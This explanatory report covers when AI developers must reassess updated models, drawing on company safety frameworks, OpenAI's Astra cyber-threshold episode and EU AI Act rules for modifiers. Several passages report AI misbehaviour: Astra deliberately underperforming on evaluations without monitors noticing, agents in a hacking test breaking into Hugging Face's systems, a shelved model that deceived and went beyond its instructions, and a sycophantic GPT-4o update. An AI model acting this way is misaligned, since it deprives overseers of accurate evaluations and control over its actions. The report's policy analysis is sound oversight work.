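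Developers also change models in response to tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the next system card, reports that OpenAI found its two new models resisted jailbreaks less well and then adjusted the models' boundaries for refusing high-risk requests. Testing is meant to prompt such changes, but they mean that the released copy differs slightly from the one that produced the worrying result. A change to refusals probably leaves the underlying ability intact, whereas further training on programming probably alters it.

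Testing the right checkpoint may still not reveal everything the model can do. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors in those tests, so the result doesn't show that Astra hid anything during its real assessment. But a low score is weaker evidence of safety when the model could have hidden its ability.

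### Trusted testers, A/B tests and experimental releases

Companies often release a model in stages, first to a few chosen testers, then to a fraction of their users, and then to everyone. Their rules differ on which stage requires an assessment.

Google DeepMind normally requires a full assessment before the first external deployment, but it may skip this for low-risk deployments, "e.g. to a small number of trusted testers". The exemption depends on the deployment, not the model's size, so a large and capable model can qualify. To skip the assessment, the company must judge that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached one of the company's thresholds. If that threshold is a critical capability level, the judgement must include a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is safe.

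Suppose Osier wants to give 20 security researchers access to Larch 1.2 before testing its hacking ability. Under this rule, Osier would have to assume that the model might be past the threshold and ask whether 20 known people, with logged access and no copy of the weights, could still do serious harm. It could not argue instead that the model is probably harmless. The condition is sensible, and outside testers often provide evidence that a full assessment needs. However, Google DeepMind sets no maximum number of testers and no time limit, and it decides for itself whether a deployment is low-risk.

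Meta has a separate rule for what it calls controlled deployments, in which it gives a model to a limited percentage of users before making it widely available. These are usually A/B tests, which compare how two groups of users respond to two versions of a product. Meta promises a preliminary assessment before a controlled deployment if the model is "reasonably likely" to be more capable in Meta's catastrophic risk areas than earlier deployments and releases. If the assessment shows materially higher risk than Meta had thought, the company must put sufficient safeguards in place before going ahead.

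If Osier had 50 million users and A/B tested Larch 1.2 on 2% of them, a million unvetted people would have access. Meta's rule is useful because it applies before that happens, but it relies on the company's guess about what the model will be able to do. If Osier didn't expect its training on programming to improve the model's hacking, it could start the A/B test without the preliminary assessment that might have corrected that belief. Meta publishes what it learned from such deployments in the report that accompanies the wide release. If Osier followed the same rule but abandoned Larch 1.2 after the A/B test, there would be no wide release, and so no report unless Osier chose to write one.

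Labelling a model "experimental" can also delay publication of its test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and soon opened it to users of its free app, without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results. Google said it had already carried out safety tests and would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks after the launch and a fuller one at the end of April. Critics complained about the delay, which doesn't show that the model was untested but did leave the public with only Google's word for its safety testing during those three weeks. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, which came a year later, a comparable launch would be an external deployment whatever the company called it. It would need a full assessment beforehand unless the company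 judged it low-risk, which would be hard to defend for a model in a free app.

A/B tests can miss problems too. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It later explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

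No company's thresholds treat sycophancy as a dangerous capability, so we can't infer from the withdrawal whether a threshold rule failed. Meta's preliminary assessment would have covered such an update only if Meta had expected it to increase abilities in areas such as hacking. The withdrawal is more relevant as evidence that developers can't always predict the effect of a combined update from the effects of its parts. Osier might approve three changes to Larch after testing each one separately and still need to test the checkpoint that contains all three.

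### A release that was "not frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said that it was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. The next day, OpenAI issued version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, which gives the company more discretion over models that are not frontier models.

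In May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, its staff explained the missing system card more fully. They said the model offered no new way of interacting with it and was not more intelligent than o3. This is a reasonable argument if both models have the same safeguards. But GPT-4.1 went on sale two days before OpenAI released o3 and its system card, so at launch outsiders could not compare GPT-4.1 with a published assessment of the stronger model. OpenAI may still have tested GPT-4.1 internally, since a company can test a model without publishing the results.

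OpenAI now documents much smaller releases. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra, and an addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October 2026. OpenAI also added an appendix to the Astra card for "dots", a line of always-on agents powered by the existing GPT-6 Astra. An addendum can be brief and rely heavily on the earlier results, but it at least shows readers which model the company considers comparable.

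### Dangerous abilities inside the company

A model can do harm before the company releases it. Someone may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may take actions that nobody authorised. Companies also use unreleased models to write code and run experiments, which gives those models access to internal systems.

Suppose the round of reinforcement learning that produces Larch 1.2 lasts 60 days, and the checkpoint from day 30 is the first to reach Osier's threshold for cyberattack. Osier's programmers start using the newest checkpoints on day 40. The company begins an A/B test on day 70 and releases the model to everyone on day 100. If the rules require an assessment only before the general release, it can come as late as day 100, 70 days after a checkpoint first reached the threshold and 60 days after employees began using the model.

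Google DeepMind says it applies its risk process throughout development "as appropriate". The company is more definite about checking a later version, such as Larch 1.2, for a material change in capability at the end of post-training. In the example, post-training ends on day 60, well before the release but 20 days after employees gained access.

Google DeepMind sorts its thresholds into those for misuse, which include weapons and cyberattack, and those for automated AI research and misalignment. A model that reaches a threshold of either type needs adequate security for its weights, even if the company only wants to continue developing it. Before external deployment, the company also requires evidence that its other safeguards are good enough. It requires this evidence before "high-risk internal deployment" only for the automated research and misalignment thresholds, and doesn't require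 it before further development for either type.

The distinction exists because the two kinds of harm arise in different places. Terrorists who want help with a weapon are probably outside Google, whereas a model that does much of the company's research could sabotage it without ever being released. Cyberattack fits this division badly because a model that is good at hacking can break out of a company's own test environment. Google DeepMind might still catch such a model through its lower warning level for stealth and situational awareness, which belongs to the second group. But a model that reached only the cyberattack threshold would not need the extra review before internal use.

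Anthropic has the most specific rule about publishing analyses of internal models. Its regular Risk Report must cover any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research on the coverage date. It must cover other internal models in use on that date only if Anthropic has decided, by the time of publication, that they could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research and that those risks significantly exceed the risks of the models in earlier reports.

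Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that it has an internal model whose risks of these kinds significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. Anthropic sets no deadline for making that determination. If Osier followed this rule, began using a new model on 1 March and made the determination on 20 May, it would have until 19 June to publish, 110 days after first use. If it had made the determination on 1 March, the analysis would have been due on 31 March.

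In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether any decision to deploy such a model internally between reports still appears reasonable. This gives the company a reason to decide carefully, because it will have to defend the decision in public later. But these conditions, like the one for public releases, leave out cyberattack. If Larch 1.2 became far better at hacking and Osier saw no greater risk of sabotage or automated research, the rule would not require an analysis, however long employees used the model.

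Meta tracks a model's performance during development and uses the results to decide when to run further evaluations. If a model becomes good at coding, Meta would typically test whether it poses cybersecurity risks. Osier could notice a problem on day 30 this way if it measured coding around then. Meta also promises to regularly assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and to give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate". It promises faster updates if it sees dangerous capabilities increasing at an unprecedented rate. Because these summaries go to authorities, the public may learn about a model's internal use only from the report that accompanies a later release.

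| Company | During training | Limited outside access | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Check for material change when a round of post-training ends | May skip the full assessment if the deployment is low-risk | Review of safeguards for high-risk use past a threshold for automated research or misalignment |
| Meta 2, April 2026 | Performance results prompt further tests | Preliminary assessment before an A/B test of a model that is probably more capable | Regular assessment; summary to authorities as appropriate |
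| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | No fixed point in its rules on Risk Reports | No separate rule in its section on timing | Analysis within 30 days of determining that a model poses significantly greater risks |

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical threshold, so the company has to test such a model before it is ready for release. This rule first applied to a model in August 2026.

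### Astra crosses a threshold before release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it released 27 days later as GPT-6 Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before the announcement. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI then paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

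OpenAI tightened security before it was sure what Astra could do, and then spent several more weeks collecting the evidence that it published on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page. If OpenAI had waited for all these results, employees would have used Astra under the older controls for most of August.

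According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first leading AI company to commit to slowing the release of a model because of its cyber abilities. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the finding about Astra and an earlier incident as reasons. In that incident, which did not involve Astra, AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems. The 1 September announcement dates this pause from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's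 largest planned run, which was for future versions of Astra, was still on hold on 18 August and restarted on 28 August.

The pause is therefore poor evidence that a capability threshold alone can stop a training run. The threshold clearly changed how OpenAI handled Astra internally, but a break-in had already shown that the company's research systems were not secure enough.

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest example of harm before release, because it happened during a test of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it, but the agents in the research environment lacked those safeguards. Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning, not every training run or experiment in which a model could use tools. It now monitors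 all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

OpenAI has since added a test before internal release as well. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, a new Astra model must pass alignment evaluations, which check whether it behaves as intended, before employees can use it. At first, only some employees can use it as a coding agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. In the Larch example, such a rule would require tests before day 40. Those tests would not by themselves detect a hacking ability that appeared on day 30, because alignment evaluations measure how a model tends to behave, not the limits of what it can do.

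None of the announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September identifies the first Astra checkpoint with Critical abilities. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI had been training or using such a checkpoint before it tightened security and, if so, for how long. Someone would have to run the later tests on the older checkpoints to find out. A rule could require developers to keep those checkpoints and retest them after a model crosses a threshold, which would show how much warning their earlier evaluations had given.

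### A shelved version between two released ones

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company had planned to launch the new model in October and expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

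OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. Nothing in Jain's explanation suggests that the model had crossed a new capability threshold, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, had already reached Critical for cyberattack. Still, the case shows that a minor update can make a model unacceptable to its own developer. A company that reused the assessment of GPT-6 Astra because the new model was only a ".1" update would have missed the problem before release.

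It also shows why a release is a poor trigger for publication. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so its *Preparedness Framework* covered the model. But a system card normally appears at launch, and this model never launched. The public learned of its faults because The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release, which the company then confirmed. A developer can also keep using a shelved model internally. Osier might decide that a future Larch was too deceptive to sell and still use its outputs to train a smaller model for customers. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants development to be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model to users. That is the right aim, but a rule that begins with a release doesn't cover models used only inside the company.

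OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares the price of GPT-6.2 Sol with that of GPT-6.1 Sol, so a 6.1 model was on sale even though GPT-6.1 Astra was not. The version numbers do not show whether OpenAI developed GPT-6.2 Astra from the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra or went back to an earlier checkpoint.

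In the company's announcement, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. This comparison measures the combined improvement since the last release. Outsiders could not have checked a comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was unreleased.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on launch day and includes a new assessment against the company's thresholds. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research) and calls it "the first model we are deploying externally" to do so. The word "externally" leaves open whether GPT-6.1 Astra, or another model OpenAI used only internally, had reached that threshold earlier.

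## The EU AI Act: when a modifier becomes the provider

Company frameworks bind only the companies that adopt them, so none would require Pell to assess its fine-tuned copy of Larch, but the EU AI Act could. The Act's duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and a firm that modifies another company's model can become the provider of the modified model. Under the European Commission's current interpretation, this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

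### What the Act leaves open

Under Article 3 of the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for money or free of charge. Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a total that includes compute used for activities such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (Recital 111). The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

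The Act covers modified models in much less detail. Recital 97 states that general-purpose models may be "further modified or fine-tuned into new models", but no article specifies how large a modification must be to create a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not address who must comply after such a change.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) currently set out when a modifier becomes the provider. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the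 Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has so far relied mainly on talks with companies. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office expects to use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

The rule for modifiers appears not to have changed in 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, took effect in July, and the summary in *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, mentions no change to the rule. Mayer Brown gives two 2026 dates for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), but these look like mistakes, because the official page gives 18 July 2025.

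### Later training by the original provider

Once a model's large pre-training run has started, the European Commission treats all further development by the original provider, or by someone working on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, both before and after release. Larch 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 are therefore one model, and would be even if Osier spent ten times as much on post-training as on the pre-training run.

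The European Commission notes in its answers to common questions about the Act that developers often make small changes to a released model, but also retrain models heavily and sell them under new names. It found it hard to define which changes matter enough to create a new model, so "for now" it counts every version from one provider's training run as the same model. This gives companies legal certainty, but outsiders may need unpublished training details to tell whether a release is legally a new model.

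The rule does not exempt Osier from assessing Larch 1.2. A provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, and must do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. The Code of Practice sets out when this more thorough work is required.

Compute also adds up across all versions of a model. A provider whose model starts below 10^25 FLOP must keep counting its compute for as long as the model exists, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP puts the model in the systemic-risk class.

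Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. Because the lifecycle rule treats later versions as the same model, the Commission accepts that a version released today may still benefit from this delay. If Osier had first sold Larch in Europe in July 2025, it could release Larch 1.2 in December 2026, after its long round of training on programming, and have until August 2027 to comply. A competitor that placed a model from a new pre-training run on the market in December 2026 would have to comply at once.

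Larch Mini is harder to classify. The Commission reads "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins. Mini could therefore belong to the Larch lifecycle and share its class. But Osier trained Mini on 20 trillion tokens, which looks like a separate large pre-training run.

If Mini is a separate model, its class depends on what counts as its compute. Under the annex to the guidelines, a provider must include the compute it used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, even for data it then discarded. It need not include the compute that went into training the teacher. Mini's total is then

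6 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^25 = 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

well above the threshold. However, a provider may leave out the cost of generating data that is publicly accessible, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. If Osier published Larch's outputs before training Mini on them, Mini's total would fall to 6 × 10^24, below the threshold, although the model would be exactly the same.

### The one-third test

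An outsider who changes a model is a "downstream modifier". For the European Commission, such a firm becomes the provider of the result only when it significantly alters how general the model is, what it can do, or how much systemic risk it poses. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is compute. If M is the training compute of the modification and C that of the original model, the modifier becomes a provider when

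M > C / 3.

For Larch 1.0 the line is at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, far above anything Pell used.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute (C) and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed value. For a model with systemic risk, that value is 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold of one third is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other models, the value is 10^23 FLOP and the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission generally regards a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

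Missing information can therefore lower the threshold a great deal. Suppose a firm uses 10^25 FLOP to modify Larch 1.0. If Osier has published the model's training compute, the firm is far below the threshold of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If Osier has published too little for anyone to estimate that figure, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the firm has used about three times that amount. This gives modifiers a reason to prefer well-documented models, but it also means that a firm's duty to assess its work can depend on what another company chose to publish.

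The Commission has the power to change the 10^25 threshold, which would also move the lower line. Raising the threshold to 10^26, for example, would raise the lower line tenfold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

Even a modifier with good records may be unsure which side of the line it is on. The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error margin of 30%. If a firm estimates that M is 0.30 times C, and both estimates are wrong by that margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as high as

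0.30 × 1.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.56,

or as low as 0.16.

It can also be unclear who the modifier is. If Pell fine-tuned Larch through an online service that Osier ran, Osier would keep control of the weights. The Commission says this control may be important in deciding who modified the model. Osier might then count as the modifier, which would make Pell's version part of Larch's lifecycle.

A firm can become the provider of a model even without changing it. Suppose Osier had clearly ruled out any distribution or use of Larch in the EU, and Wick had obtained the model elsewhere and put its agent on the EU market. The Commission would consider Wick the provider of Larch itself.

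### What the modifier then has to do

A modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model does not have to test the model for dangerous capabilities. Following Recital 109, it has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

If the original model is in the systemic-risk class and the modifier uses more than a third of the original's training compute to change it, the Commission presumes that the modified model is in the class too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. It can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones,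 but not by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats these as a way of managing the risk rather than as evidence that the risk is absent.

The rules are less clear when the original model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The compute used to train the original model counts towards the modified model's total. A firm that adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model of 8 × 10^24 therefore reaches 1.2 × 10^25, and because it has added more than a third of the original compute, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. If it adds only 2.5 × 10^24, the total is still above 10^25, but the modification is about 31% of the original compute, so the firm is not a provider under the indicative test. If the original developer had done the same additional training, it would have had to notify the Commission.

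A modification that adds up to a third of the original model's compute can take any model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP past the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission's draft of April 2025, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, made a modifier that took the total past 10^25 the provider of a model with systemic risk if it knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the model for systemic risk, since the original had been exempt. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines has no such rule. The Commission could still argue that passing 10^25 is itself a significant change in systemic risk, but it has not told modifiers so.

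### Large additions that stay under the line

Suppose a firm uses 10^25 FLOP to modify a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The firm does not become a provider, because the modification used only 20% of the original compute and the threshold is about a third (1.7 × 10^25 FLOP). A company that trained a new model from scratch with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, the systemic-risk threshold, would have to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks. The modifier has no duties as a provider, even though it used almost as much compute and started from a much more capable model.

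Several modifications in a row can together add far more compute than any one of them. For example, three firms could modify a model one after another, each adding 30% to the compute behind the model it received.

| Modifier | Compute added, as a share of the model received | Compute added, as a share of the first model | Total, with the first model as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% | 1.30 |
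| Second | 30% | 39% | 1.69 |
| Third | 30% | 51% | 2.20 |

If each firm compares the compute it added with that of the model it received, none of them exceeds the threshold. The last model still has about 2.2 times the compute of the first, and the three modifications together used more compute than the first developer did. If eight firms in turn each added just under a third, the total compute would grow almost tenfold.

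The guidelines do not address such chains. The outcome depends largely on the phrase "original model", which the Commission does not define for this case. If it means the first model in the chain, the second and third firms both exceed the threshold, since their modifications used 39% and 51% of that model's training compute. If it means the model each firm received, no firm exceeds it. The second reading fits the annex better, because the compute behind borrowed weights counts towards a model's total, but it leaves the most capable model in the chain without a new provider. Another option is to add up all the modifications since the last assessment, as a careful developer would when choosing a baseline for its own updates, but the third firm might not know what the first had done. The guidelines also leave open whether a single firm that trains in several rounds must add the rounds together.

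### Cursor's Composer models

In July 2025 the Commission expected that few modifications would meet its criterion. A clear example of one that did appeared in March 2026. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. On that figure, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the amount at which a modifier becomes a provider.

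The exact ratio is uncertain, because The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports Robinson's figure as a quarter of the "pretraining", which is only part of the compute. The company's own account of the next version is clearer. In Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it puts the share of compute that went into additional training and reinforcement learning at 85%. Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, so

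M / C = 0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 5.7,

about 17 times the one-third line. No plausible error in the estimates would bring it below.

The training changed some abilities much more than others. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. On CursorBench, Cursor's own test based on real coding sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On the public test SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi scored 65.1 when Cursor tested it but 73.0 according to Moonshot, so the improvement may be very small. Neither test measures a dangerous capability.

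If Cursor offers these models in the EU, the one-third test makes it their provider. Cursor could argue that a model specialised in programming is no longer general-purpose. The April 2025 draft guidelines partly supported that argument by listing a model trained only on code as one that might fall outside the rules. The final guidelines do not include this example, and Composer began as a general-purpose model.

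The published compute shares do not show whether Composer 2 has systemic risk. If a quarter of its compute came from Kimi K2.5, its total exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold if Moonshot used more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi uses 32 billion parameters per token, so by the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, Moonshot would have reached that figure after about 13 trillion tokens. Developers often train on more than that, and one of the Commission's examples is a model with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. Composer 2 may well be above the threshold, but knowing for certain would require Moonshot's figures.

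Cursor trains Composer on its users' interactions and releases an improved checkpoint several times a day. Under the lifecycle rule, original providers don't have to treat each checkpoint as a new model, which would be absurd. But a lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and Moonshot, not Cursor, did that run. The guidelines do not specify whether a modifier that becomes a provider gets its own lifecycle, or whether Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are one model or two.

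### The April draft and the July text

Under the European Commission's final text, Larch 1.1 and Larch 1.2 are both versions of Larch. The April 2025 draft would have treated each as a "distinct model" that needed a separate risk assessment, because it applied compute thresholds to the original provider as well as to outsiders. For a provider modifying its own model with systemic risk, the threshold was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of later training. Larch 1.1 used 5 × 10^24 and Larch 1.2 used 3 × 10^25. The Commission dropped this rule, but some online summaries still repeat it.

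| | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A model is normally general-purpose above | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Line for outsiders, systemic-risk model | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP | A third of the original's compute; about 3.3 × 10^24 if unknown |
| Line for outsiders, other general-purpose models | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP | A third of the original's compute; about 3.3 × 10^22 if unknown |
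| Outsider takes the total past 10^25 FLOP | Becomes provider of a systemic-risk model if it should know the original figure | No separate rule |
| Later training by the original provider | New model above the same lines | Always the same model |

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) correctly says that the threshold now applies only to outsiders. It describes the test for outsiders as the same in the draft and final texts, but the draft used fixed amounts of compute and the final text uses a share of the original model's compute. This matters most for the largest models. Under the draft, a firm modifying Larch 1.0 would have become a provider at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the final threshold is 24 times higher. The firm that added 10^25 FLOP to a model of 5 × 10^25 would also have been a provider under the draft, as would all three firms in the chain if they had started from that model.

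The draft also stated explicitly that the duties of a modifier of a systemic-risk model were not limited to the modification. The modifier had to assess the modified model anew, using whatever information was available about the original. The final guidelines omit this explanation. They limit only the documentation and copyright duties to the modification, so the modifier presumably still has to assess the whole model.

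For original providers, the change removed a numerical trigger like the ones Anthropic and Google DeepMind later dropped from their own policies. Under the draft, Osier could have calculated in advance that Larch 1.2 needed a separate assessment. Osier now has a continuous duty, which also covers smaller updates, but what each update requires is more open to dispute.

### Why the line is so high

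The Commission starts from the Blue Guide, the EU's general guidance on product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. But the Commission says in its summary of the guidelines that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive regulation. A small firm that wanted to fine-tune a model on a billion tokens, as in Pell's case, would probably give up if it first had to set up a full programme of risk assessment.

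The Commission also believes that Osier, when it assessed Larch, could not reasonably have allowed for the change in systemic risk from a modification above the one-third line. This implies that Osier should allow for smaller modifications, at least those it can foresee. Osier published the weights of Larch 1.0, so it should expect someone to train the model on software flaws. It is harder to see how Osier could anticipate the work of the third firm in a chain.

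The Commission justifies a relative line by the size of the models. Training a model of P parameters on d tokens takes about 6Pd operations. If the original developer trained it on D tokens, the ratio is

M / C ≈ 6Pd / 6PD = d / D.

The number of parameters cancels out, so for models of any size the test is, in effect, whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For Larch 1.0, whose C also includes post-training, Pell would need about 13 trillion tokens of articles about software flaws, and it is doubtful that so many exist.

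The criterion is weak because it measures how much training a modifier did, but the danger depends more on what the training was about. By this test, 14 trillion tokens of recipes would make Pell a provider, but a billion tokens about software flaws would not, even if they made Larch much better at hacking. In the April draft, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification had yet significantly changed systemic risk. If that was right, a high threshold did no harm at the time, but the draft gave no evidence for this.

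The Commission could have judged modifications by how far they change a model's behaviour instead of by compute. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses two ways to measure that change. One compares the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, and the other uses proxies such as the compute and data that went into the modification. According to the European Commission (2025), the series of studies that includes this one informed the guidelines. A direct comparison might detect that Pell's version had become much better at hacking, but Pell would have to run the tests before it knew whether it had any duties. Compute is far easier to check, though the Commission says it may change its approach as technology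 and the market evolve.

The one-third compute threshold is formally only an indicator, and the legal test is whether the modification causes a significant change. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this as a case-by-case assessment. Pell could then be a provider despite its tiny budget, if its fine-tune significantly changed the systemic risk. But the Commission's summary describes the exceptional cases in which a modifier becomes a provider as "specifically" those above one third. The guidelines also state that a model below the compute threshold for general-purpose models can exceptionally qualify as one, but they mention no such exception for modifiers.

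Sun and colleagues also argue that the guidelines never clearly define an AI model, which leaves it uncertain whether some modified models are unregulated. Pell could reasonably conclude that it has no duty to assess its version of Larch. The Commission could correct that by stating that a modification below the one-third threshold counts if it gives the model a dangerous new capability, but it would then have to decide how much testing a small firm must do to check for one.

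## The EU Code of Practice: reassessing a model after release

As the original provider of a model with systemic risk, Osier must keep assessing Larch for as long as the model exists. The Act sets no timetable, but the Safety and Security chapter (10 July 2025) of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does. Independent experts wrote the Code, which is voluntary. Suppose Osier has signed it.

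### From the first release to the first update

Osier must complete a full assessment before it puts Larch on the European market. It must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattack; and large-scale manipulation of people. For each, it tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. That decision must include a safety margin, partly because the model may improve after the assessment. If the risk is too high, Osier must add safeguards and assess the model again.

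Osier must give its testers the version of Larch with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time, which for most tests means at least 20 working days. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The tests must account for the tools people are likely to use with the model. If Osier knew that people were building agents like Wick's around similar models, and could not rule out the same use of Larch, it would have to test Larch with comparable tools.

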